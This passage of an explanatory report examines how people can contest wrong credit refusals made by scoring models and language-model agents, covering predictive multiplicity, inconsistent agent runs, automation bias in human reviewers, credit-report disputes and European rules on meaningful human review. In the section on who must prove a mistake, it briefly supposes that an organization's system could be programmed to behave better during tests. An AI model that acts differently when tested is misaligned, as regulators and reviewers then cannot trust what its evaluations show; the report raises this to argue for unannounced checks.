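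In a simplified version of their proof, the lender's threshold is a 50% chance of repaying. One applicant's true chance is 20%, the model estimates 40%, and the lender refuses. A very similar applicant's true chance is 26%, but the model estimates 52% and the lender approves. The refused applicant can point to a nearly identical person who got the loan, but both should have been refused.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove the same limit for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same decision. They let their example model overfit, and it was 68% accurate, whereas approving everyone would have been 70% accurate. A real lender's model should behave less erratically, but the same reasoning would apply.

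An anomaly like this is still worth reporting. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. An approval for the larger loan should easily be enough to trigger a review.

### Wrong data and neglected evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversal: wrong data, neglected evidence, and disagreement among equally good models.

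The simplest case is a decision based on wrong data. If the lender's own model would approve the corrected file, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning that model. But the correction must change the result. The courier's real income brings the debt payments within the 40% limit. If it were $3,500, the agent would still have made a mistake, but payments would be 41% of income and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore show people the data used about them and let them run the model on corrected values.

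Neglected evidence means facts that the lender never considered. Suppose that 86% of people with a certain applicant's details repay, but 94% of those who have also kept the same clients for five years do. If the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, it should refuse the applicant based on the original details but approve them once it knows about the clients. The lender rarely has the 94% figure because it never collected the data, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the new fact matters enough. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation.

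They also offer a proof that accurate estimates based on more evidence never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true at an approval threshold of 50% but not at every threshold. Suppose 95% of a group will repay, so a lender with a 90% threshold approves them all and is wrong about 5%. New evidence then shows that a third of the group has an 85% chance of repaying and the rest are certain to repay. The lender refuses that third, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong about 28% of the group. The lender still benefits if a default costs it much more than a lost customer. The safer claim is that more evidence doesn't raise the expected cost of a lender's mistakes, as long as its threshold reflects those costs and the evidence is cheap to collect.

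Neglected evidence could help Mei even though the agent applied the bank's rule correctly. If the client had paid her retainer every month for years, that would bear on whether Mei will repay, which is what the bank wants to know. But the framework takes the lender's principles as given, so it doesn't help someone who thinks those principles are unfair.

### Equally good models that disagree

A lender makes some arbitrary choices when it trains a scoring model, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, an applicant can ask why that model's prediction should count.

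Suppose the lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve a refused applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues measure the disagreement like this:

disagreement = min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30

When 70% of models refuse a person and 30% approve, only one of the two decisions can be right on the evidence. If it is approval, 70% of the models are wrong, and if it is refusal, 30% are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.

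The measure has a flaw for this purpose, because it ignores which decision the applicant received.

| Models that would approve | Disagreement | Position of someone the lender refused |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 0.30 | Most models support the refusal |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | The choice of model decided the case |
| 70 of 100 | 0.30 | Most models contradict the refusal |
| 95 of 100 | 0.05 | Almost every model contradicts the refusal |

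The applicant in the last row has the best case but the lowest score. A lender should therefore report the share of models that would have approved the person. It also needs to sample enough models, because if 5% of all possible models disagree with the rest, a sample of ten will miss the disagreement about 60% of the time.

Disagreement between models is weaker evidence of a wrong decision than an incorrect income figure. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical predictions, stresses that disagreement shows whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it was correct. The reason for the disagreement also matters. An applicant whose estimates run from 88% to 92% is borderline, but a range of 60% to 99% means the models have little information about similar people, and more evidence could settle the question.

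Training and checking many models costs money, but the models may disagree about only a small number of people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns predictions of reoffending, concludes that disagreement can be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much models disagree about each person, which would let a lender find the cases that need a closer look.

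### When the same agent gives different answers

A language model agent can reach different verdicts on the same case. Han ran a small model with ordinary randomness five times on each of his 32 invented cases. A single agent gave conflicting verdicts in 13 cases, and a chain of five agents did so in 25. The much stronger commercial model described earlier almost never changed its verdict.

Other tasks produce a similar range. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that mark answers against a list of criteria. On a set of chemistry answers, one model changed about 3% of its verdicts at least once over five runs, and every change came where its average estimate was close to 50%. Luna, a language model, was consistent on 71 of 82 judgements. Turning randomness off doesn't always help. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks with randomness off and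 found that two small models were perfectly consistent, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time.

Conflicting runs should count as evidence against a refusal. The calculation for 100 models also applies to 100 runs, because it assumes only that one decision is right and that the system sometimes reaches the other. If an agent refuses the same file in six of ten runs and approves it in four, at least 40% of those runs reached the wrong decision. The lender also has no reason to prefer the run it happened to use.

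Runs of the agent don't support approval as strongly as a set of equally good scoring models would, because those models have all been shown to predict repayment. If nobody has tested whether the agent can do this, its approvals deserve no more trust than its refusals, and a person should decide the case afresh. When the runs disagree about a fact, such as whether a deposit is income, the lender can check the bank statement.

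Agreement between runs proves much less than disagreement does. The agent might misread the courier's app deposits every time, and turning off randomness could hide disagreement without improving the answer. Only the lender can run these tests, and it could run the agent several times before sending a refusal.

### Letting applicants test the decision

Huang and Grote find that which mistakes people could discover from counterfactual explanations depends heavily on which explanation the lender sends. The courier's lender could truthfully write, "If your monthly debt payments had been $160 lower, we would have approved the loan," which gives the courier no hint of the mistake. It could also truthfully write, "If your monthly income had been $3,600, we would have approved the loan." The courier earns $4,000 and would know at once that something was wrong.

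For errors like this, Huang and Grote recommend the much simpler check of asking people to confirm the data on file. If the lender uses an agent, it also has to show them how the agent interpreted the data. The courier's bank statements were accurate, so confirming them would not have revealed the missing $800.

Counterfactuals are more useful for finding discrimination. "If you had been white, we would have approved the loan" is strong evidence, but software designed to advise applicants considers only things they can change, so it won't produce that sentence. A model may also disadvantage only people with a particular combination of characteristics. For example, it might still refuse a Black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but approve her if both were. Checking every combination takes seven tests for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

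Errors of judgement are harder to detect. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a man, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The explanation can help him spot the error only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

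Huang and Grote propose letting people choose which changes to test on the model, with a limit on the number of tests. This would stop the lender from sending only the explanations that suit it. The limit makes it harder to reconstruct the model or infer private information. People may not know what to ask, so a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

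Their proposal assumes a fully automated decision. If an agent randomly reverses its decision in one run out of ten on an unchanged file, a single approval after an applicant changes a name proves little, so the lender would need to run each version of the file several times. Even then, the tests wouldn't help an applicant who objects to the rule itself. Mei could learn that a 90-day notice period would have got her the loan, but not why the bank chose 90 days.

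### Who has to prove the mistake

Huang and Grote accept that the affected person has to detect the error. But the lender has the data, the model and the records, so an applicant who gets only a list of reasons may be unable to prove even an obvious mistake.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in credit, employment, housing, criminal justice and other areas. Among resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, such as its outputs, and in 1 of the 11 where they had not. Successes included settlements of at least $50,000 and findings by regulators.

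Stewart warns that these figures don't show what access to evidence would do for everyone else, because lawyers avoid cases they can't prove and people with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence. One researcher classified every case, and 17 of the 28 cases without evidence were still open. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference among people who had evidence.

Stewart would give people 30 days to request access to a testing tool and let them submit up to 50 altered versions of their file. The organization would have to test these on the version of the model that made the decision. If changing something that shouldn't matter, such as a name, reversed the result, the organization would have to justify the difference. If it had lost the evidence, that would count against it. An organization might program its system to behave better during tests, so Stewart also proposes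 unannounced checks by regulators.

Shifting the burden of proof matters more than the 50 tests, which many applicants would never run. A lender could start by including in every refusal the figures it used. If the courier then produced a contract and bank statements showing a likely mistake, the lender would have to justify the refusal using the corrected file. In a dispute about judgement, the lender should run the comparisons itself, because only it has the models. In a dispute about a rule, it should supply the reason. The applicant would still have to say what seems wrong, so the lender would not have to defend every refusal in detail.

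### The mistakes a lender may choose to accept

Lenders can object that some wrong refusals are unavoidable. Suppose a lender earns $500 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,500 on each default. It breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay, so it refuses 1,000 people who each have an 80% chance of repaying. About 800 of them would have repaid, but the lender can't tell which 800. If it approved everyone, it would earn $400,000 from those who repaid and lose $900,000 on those who defaulted.

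Freiesleben and colleagues would call those 800 refusals wrong in fact but right on the evidence. They describe the threshold as a choice about inductive risk, meaning how much error a decision-maker will accept when it can't be certain. An applicant who says only "I would have repaid" has therefore given the lender no reason to change its decision. If that claim were enough, the lender would have to approve nearly everyone who complained, and other borrowers would pay for the defaults.

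By the same argument, disagreement between a lender's models should trigger a review, not automatic approval. If a lender had to approve anyone whom even one of its 100 models would approve, it would rely on the most optimistic estimate in every case, and more of its borrowers would default. The reviewer can look for evidence that the models lacked. If most of the models would approve, the lender should have to explain why it is upholding the refusal.

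A lender can choose its own threshold and still make a mistake in applying it. The courier met the lender's debt limit, so the refusal was a mistake. Mei's second refusal is harder to judge because the bank chose the rule behind it deliberately, as it would a threshold. The bank can reasonably want a fixed rule that treats all applicants alike and costs little to apply. But it should be able to say whether people with short-notice retainers repay less often. If it has never checked, it doesn't know whether the rule reduces its risk or only turns away good customers.

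## How people review decisions a machine has already made

The courier's contract and bank statements can reverse the refusal only if a reviewer reads them and is willing to contradict the agent. In experiments, some people follow a machine when it is wrong, and others overrule it when it is right. In nearly all of these experiments, people see the machine's advice before deciding, as an underwriter would, which is closer to human approval than to human review. The US system for disputing credit reports shows what happens when millions of people ask for a record to be checked again.

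### Bankers advised by a discriminatory AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. In the lending half of the study, each applicant received a small loan that tripled in value, then chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict who would be among the best payers. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

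1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these, 460 chose alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. The researchers warned the group that saw the generic model's grades that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

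Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one.

The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those advised by the fair model still favoured Germans but not women, while those advised by the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The warning and the experts' fairly sceptical attitude therefore did not keep the model's bias out of the results. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

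The choices were much simpler than deciding on a loan file, and the models scored the same people they had been trained on, so their advice was probably better than a lender's model would give on new applicants. The professionals' reluctance to follow it may therefore have hurt their results more than it would at work.

### Green and Chen's loan experiments

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers, rather than bankers, to predict how likely borrowers were to default, with or without an algorithm's estimate. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) summarises the three standards they used to judge the participants. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it. They should be able to judge their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and rely on the algorithm accordingly. They should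 also use it without bias over race, gender or other sensitive characteristics.

Only the accuracy standard was consistently met. Participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better, and responded to its advice in biased ways. A lender that measured only average accuracy would have called this a success. But a reviewer has to recognise when the algorithm is wrong in a particular case, and these participants couldn't do that reliably.

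In a later experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions in simulated government programmes, including one that lent money for home improvements. Seeing a risk estimate made participants in the loan programme more risk-averse, so they gave 8.3% less aid. An underwriter who reads an agent's risk summary could become stricter than the lender's policy requires, even if every figure in the summary is right.

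### Loan officers who overrule a model

Field studies give a more favourable picture of human judgement, at least when people have information the model lacks. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019 working paper; published in a journal in 2020) reports an experiment with a company that scores business customers for their suppliers. The suppliers act as lenders by letting customers pay later. Each sees a machine-generated credit score and recommended credit limit for every customer. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers a slider, initially set to the machine's recommendation, to raise or lower the limit based on their own expertise and private information.

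Suppliers with the slider departed from the machine's recommendations by 18% more than the others did. They raised some limits and cut others, and the increases were larger on average. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. But all of the improvement came from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts, and the slider made no measurable difference for other customers. When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but won larger orders, which may have been a deliberate trade-off.

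*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at a top-ten car lender, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse than the algorithm on riskier, more complex ones. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

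These results fit together if the value of human judgement depends on what the person knows and wants, not on how complicated the case is. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found this at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to enter in a form, such as an impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. A supplier who has dealt with a firm for years also has information to add to the firm's score, as does a courier with a contract that the agent never saw.

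In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, ASU News, 2026).

Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, so none of these field studies has data on whether refused applicants would have repaid. A study can show that loan officers improved profits without showing whether they reversed any wrong refusals.

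### Checking what a language model wrote

An agent can give an underwriter a fluent argument for a credit score as well as the score itself. Several recent experiments measured how such answers affect people's reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong, and they did so on more than half the puzzles. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

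Expertise doesn't stop a machine's errors from misleading reviewers. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI and taught about its limits, six cases to diagnose with a chatbot's advice. Half of them received advice with planted errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The study is small, and checking a diagnosis differs from checking an income calculation, where the reviewer can add up the deposits.

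The best evidence so far on how people supervise agents comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. That can work well for programmers, who soon find out if the code fails, but an underwriter who approves a wrong refusal usually hears nothing more about it.

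Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders and industry observers fear "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time. Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, reports warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI can reinforce bad decisions and narrow the range of views inside a bank. Both articles report concerns rather than measurements, and no bank has published how many of its agents' mistakes its staff miss.

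### Credit report disputes

The right to dispute a credit report entry under the Fair Credit Reporting Act looks much like human review. The bureau must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", normally within 30 days. Within five business days it must pass all the relevant information to the furnisher (the bank, card issuer or debt collector that supplied the entry). The bureau must correct or delete anything that proves wrong or that it can't verify, and report the result in writing.

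Suppose a consumer settled a $5,000 card debt for $2,000, but their credit report still shows it as unpaid. The consumer sends the credit bureau an explanation and the settlement letter. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against Experian, one of the largest bureaus, describes what usually happens next. The bureau sends the furnisher, the company that reported the debt, a one-page electronic form with the consumer's details and a three-digit code for the type of dispute, sometimes with a short description and attachments. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code for whether the entry is accurate or needs changing or deleting. The bureau and the furnisher typically have no other contact about the dispute.

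The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reported in *Automated Injustice* (2009) that some furnishers only compared a dispute with the record the consumer was disputing. The credit bureaus then adopted the furnisher's answer, so nobody investigated the complaint itself. The Center blamed incentives, since furnishers pay the bureaus and consumers don't. Ten years later, after new rules for furnishers and a settlement between the bureaus and state attorneys general, the Center's *Automated Injustice Redux* reported that consumers were still struggling to get errors fixed.

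In their defence, the bureaus argue that furnishers have their own legal duty to report accurately and answer disputes properly, according to a CFPB report quoted by Sovern. This is reasonable up to a point, because the furnisher holds the account records and the bureau doesn't. But the argument fails when those records are wrong, as they would be if the card issuer had never recorded the settlement.

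The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025. It alleges that Experian's process loses evidence at every step:

- The online form has no option for a settled debt, so it tells consumers to choose "Account paid in full". The furnisher then receives a general code for disputes about account status.
- Staff sometimes leave out documents that consumers sent, although company policy requires them to attach relevant ones.
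- Experian accepts answers that can't be true, such as an overdue balance larger than the total owed. It sometimes alters an illogical answer by a fixed rule to make it look consistent, without asking the furnisher.
- It doesn't consult cheap and reliable sources, such as bankruptcy court records, that would settle the matter.

In 2020, Experian's automated system allegedly rejected corrections that some furnishers submitted for accounts that wrongly listed a person as a joint user. Staff who reviewed the rejections allegedly didn't make the corrections either, so more than 1,700 files stayed wrong even though the furnishers had already agreed with the consumers.

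Experian has contested the case, and no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. According to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc.*, the early arguments were mostly about time limits. The judge twice dismissed some claims with permission to amend them, then let the second amended complaint proceed in October 2025. Experian answered it in November, and in 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. The CFPB kept this case but dropped six other actions over credit reporting, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

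Experian typically handles more than a million disputes a month. Having people spend ten minutes on each would take about 1,000 full-time staff. The law doesn't specify how long a reasonable investigation takes, and consumers can't see how much time was spent on theirs. A language model could read a settlement letter in seconds and send the furnisher a proper account of the dispute, so bureaus no longer have a good excuse for reducing disputes to three-digit codes. But if the model's summary replaced the letter, the furnisher would still judge the dispute without seeing the evidence.

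### Evidence that people don't simply defer

Some researchers have looked for automation bias and not found it. Gaudeul and colleagues say the professionals in their study showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. They also cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

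In the experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to pursue childcare benefit fraud had made them more alert to such bias. An experimenter looking only at averages could miss this selective deference, which would be especially harmful in lending. A reviewer might accept the agent's negative assessment of a borrower from one group but scrutinize the same assessment of a borrower from another.

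*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice didn't reduce its quality. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved, but not because they thought the banker had improved it. This helped them because the advice was good. An underwriter's name on a refusal letter might similarly make an applicant more likely to accept a wrong refusal.

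### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee governments' algorithms. Drawing on this research, he argued that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when something goes wrong. He proposed that an agency first show that using an algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and that the public then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

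In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers argue that oversight sometimes works, citing child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But participants in the researchers' own experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers conclude that the law should require tests of whether human oversight works in each use, which is close to what Green wanted.

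Such tests need a right answer for comparison, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why there may not be one. A person overseeing a hiring system has to apply discrimination law, which depends more on context and judges' intuition than on any statistical measure the system's maker chose. If nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided, it is hard to show that the machine misled the actual overseer. The courier's case is easier because the deposits are either wages or transfers. A lender could put a misread deposit in a file and see whether its reviewers notice the error.

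Green's critique is strongest against human approval, which can make a bad process look safe, and weaker against human review that an applicant requests. Without a reviewer, the courier would have a correct contract and nobody to show it to. Green's demand for evidence still applies, because a lender that offers reviews without knowing whether its reviewers can find mistakes is making the promise he objects to. The public vote doesn't apply to a private bank, but a regulator could ask for the same evidence.

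### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Seeing the machine's answer before deciding clearly influences people, but there is almost no evidence on loss of skill in lending.

A reviewer who has seen two hundred correct summaries has some reason to check the next one less carefully. The coding agent's users behaved this way, and bankers fear the same will happen with their reviewers. But Green and Chen's participants didn't rely more on an algorithm when it performed better, and the European professionals distrusted an accurate one. Those professionals said they got no feedback on whether the AI had been right. Trust probably grows with how often the machine seems right, which can differ a lot from how often it is right. At a lender where wrongly refused applicants rarely complain, an agent can make mistakes every day and still seem reliable.

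Time pressure is the most obvious reason reviewers defer to the agent and the easiest to fix, but more time may not be enough. A reviewer with a two-minute target can't check six months of bank deposits and has to trust the agent's total. But Shaw and Nave also ran their puzzles with a time limit, and in another version with feedback and payment for right answers, and the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered accuracy in both versions.

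Anchoring means starting from a number or answer and adjusting too little. In the European experiment, the AI's grades affected choices even after the researchers accounted for the characteristics the professionals could see. Anchoring would produce this effect, but so would sensibly treating the grade as extra information. The warned group's swing towards men is harder to explain as sensible use of the grade. Anchoring isn't absolute, since the suppliers moved their slider even though it started at the machine's recommendation. The courier's reviewer starts from $3,200, which is a plausible figure, and may check only its plausibility.

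Fear of blame could also make reviewers uphold refusals. If an underwriter reverses a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to the underwriter, but it never sees the payments it misses when an underwriter upholds a wrong refusal. In the European study's follow-up interviews, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. There were only 13 interviewees, and none of the lending experiments varied the penalty for being wrong. The car lender's results suggest that underwriters can also be pushed toward approval if they gain from approving loans, so reviewers' decisions probably depend on what the lender rewards.

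The evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who were used to AI assistance in colonoscopies. Working without it, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the drop. Underwriters who no longer calculate income themselves could similarly lose the ability to spot a misread deposit. That loss would affect both approvals and reviews, since the same staff often do both.

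### From approval to review on request

Reviewers who look only at contested decisions have a large advantage, because errors can be much more common among those decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year and its agent gets 200 of them wrong. If 100 of the wrongly refused applicants object, along with 300 people whose refusals were right, then 25% of the contested refusals are wrong, compared with 2% of all refusals.

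| | Approving every refusal | Reviewing objections only |
|---|---|---|
| Files to check | 10,000 | 400 |
| Files with a mistake | 200 | 100 |
| Share with a mistake | 2% | 25% |
| Time for a ten-minute check of each file | 1,667 hours | 67 hours |
| Time per mistake, if the check finds them all | 8 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

An approver who accepts the agent's refusals without checking them will be wrong 2% of the time, but a reviewer who does the same after an objection will be wrong in one case in four. Trusting the agent is therefore much less reasonable when reviewing objections, and staff who move to that task from approving refusals may not adjust. Review also does not help the 100 people who never objected, who may not have known that the agent miscounted their income.

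The applicant can also tell the reviewer where to look and supply new evidence. In the field studies, people improved on the model when they had information it lacked, and a good objection provides such information. None of the lending experiments gave reviewers a complaint or new documents, so nobody has measured how much this helps. The credit bureaus' record suggests that the benefit disappears when the objection reaches the reviewer only as a code.

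Other problems remain or get worse. The reviewer still sees the agent's answer, which is now also the lender's official decision. Reversing it means telling a colleague, or the manager who chose the agent, that they were wrong. The reviewer also knows that this person has been refused, which the professionals in the European experiment didn't know about any of their applicants. A reviewer who asks "Is there a good reason to change this?" will change fewer decisions than one who asks "What should we decide about this person?" The courier's lender can affect which question its reviewers ask by choosing what they see first and whether they calculate the income before seeing the agent's figure.

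## Setting up a human review that can change the decision

European regulators and courts have often had to judge whether a person really took part in an automated decision or only signed it. Their tests address a narrow legal question, but a lender in any country can use them to check whether its reviewers could have corrected the decision to refuse the courier.

### When a person's involvement counts

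The EU's data protection authorities set out the basic test for human involvement in their joint guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, revised in 2018. Spain's authority, the AEPD, restates it in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The firm should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. An underwriter who weighs an agent's recommendation against other factors passes this test, but if the underwriter routinely applies the recommendation, the decision is still solely automated.

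The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after its software flagged it. The court held that Uber hadn't shown these checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had neither examples nor a count of cases in which the team talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, reported that a lower court had accepted Uber's account of these checks. Some of the Kraków staff may well have investigated carefully, but Uber couldn't prove it. A lender that keeps no record of what its reviewers opened and changed would have the same problem.

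In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically suspending drivers between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first.

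The most detailed tests come from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, in draft guidance of March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person involved must:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
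- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

A person must review every decision before the firm applies it, so spot checks don't count. Typing in the data for a system to judge doesn't count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank changes credit limits automatically and has a person look only if the customer objects, and the ICO treats those decisions as solely automated.

This guidance isn't final. The ICO plans to build a statutory code on it, and on 13 November 2026 its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO has also asked firms for evidence about agents, including how to log what the agents do, according to Rijo (2026), *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

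The ICO uses "human involvement" for human approval before a decision takes effect and "human intervention" for a human review that the person asks for afterwards. If a UK lender's approvers are meaningfully involved, data protection law doesn't oblige it to offer a review, so the lender has an incentive to assume that they are. But if they only glance at the agent's memo, the lender has been making solely automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. In its impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) found evidence that firms apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. A lender that offers a review to everyone it refuses doesn't have to rely on its approvals being meaningful.

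The tests translate into questions that a lender can put to its own staff.

| Test | Question about the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer approve the courier's loan without anyone else's permission? |
| Competence | Does the reviewer know how the agent sorts deposits, and which kinds it tends to misread? |
| All relevant data | Did the reviewer open the bank statements, or only the agent's summary? |
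| Hearing the person | Did anyone ask the courier what the app deposits were? |
| Real influence | Can the lender produce cases in which a reviewer changed the result? |
| Timing | Could the reviewer still change the result when the file arrived? |
| Freedom to disagree | What happens to the reviewer if a reversed refusal ends in default? |

### Who reviews, and what they see first

An underwriter who reconsiders their own refusal may have to admit a mistake, and US rules require different staff to handle some mortgage appeals. If an agent refused the loan alone, any employee counts as different staff, so it matters more who the reviewer reports to. A reviewer whose manager bought the agent, or is responsible for the money it saves, has a reason not to find its mistakes. Having the reviewer report to the head of complaints or the head of risk avoids this conflict.

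Using a separate review team has drawbacks. The team sees fewer applications and may know less about credit, and a small lender may have only two people who can read a self-employed applicant's accounts. The original underwriter could also fix an obvious slip in minutes. A sensible compromise is to let the original underwriter reverse a refusal, but have someone else review it before the lender upholds it.

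The nearest evidence comes from a bank that regularly moved loan officers to new borrowers. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that officers who expected a successor to take over their borrowers reported more bad news about them, and did so more accurately. This suggests that people are more candid when someone else will soon see the file. But these officers were reporting on loans already made, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing reviews of refusals by the same staff with reviews by different staff.

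Researchers have tested more directly what a reviewer should see first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some versions of the task made people think before accepting the AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw it. These versions reduced overreliance on the AI more than adding explanations did, but people rated the most effective versions worst.

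Deciding before seeing the agent's verdict can also lead reviewers to reject correct verdicts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A lender that hides the agent's verdict until the reviewer has decided should therefore expect its reviewers to be more independent but to reverse a few correct decisions.

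Another compromise is to show the reviewer the agent's work only after they have reached their own figure. The courier's reviewer could work out the monthly income from the objection, the original bank statements and the contract, and record it. The software would then show the agent's list of deposits and mark every line where the reviewer and the agent disagree. The reviewer would have to explain the $800 difference instead of deciding whether $3,200 looks reasonable.

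Showing reviewers the agent's verdict first can save time. With the agent's list open, a reviewer could go straight to the excluded deposits and might find the mistake in two minutes. That works well when the applicant can say exactly what is wrong. Most lenders' letters don't tell applicants enough to do that, so reviewers at those lenders should start from the documents.

### New evidence, authority and reasons

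ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) asks firms to give reviewers the original facts the system used and to require them to consider anything the affected person adds. Without new evidence, a reviewer mostly repeats the agent's work.

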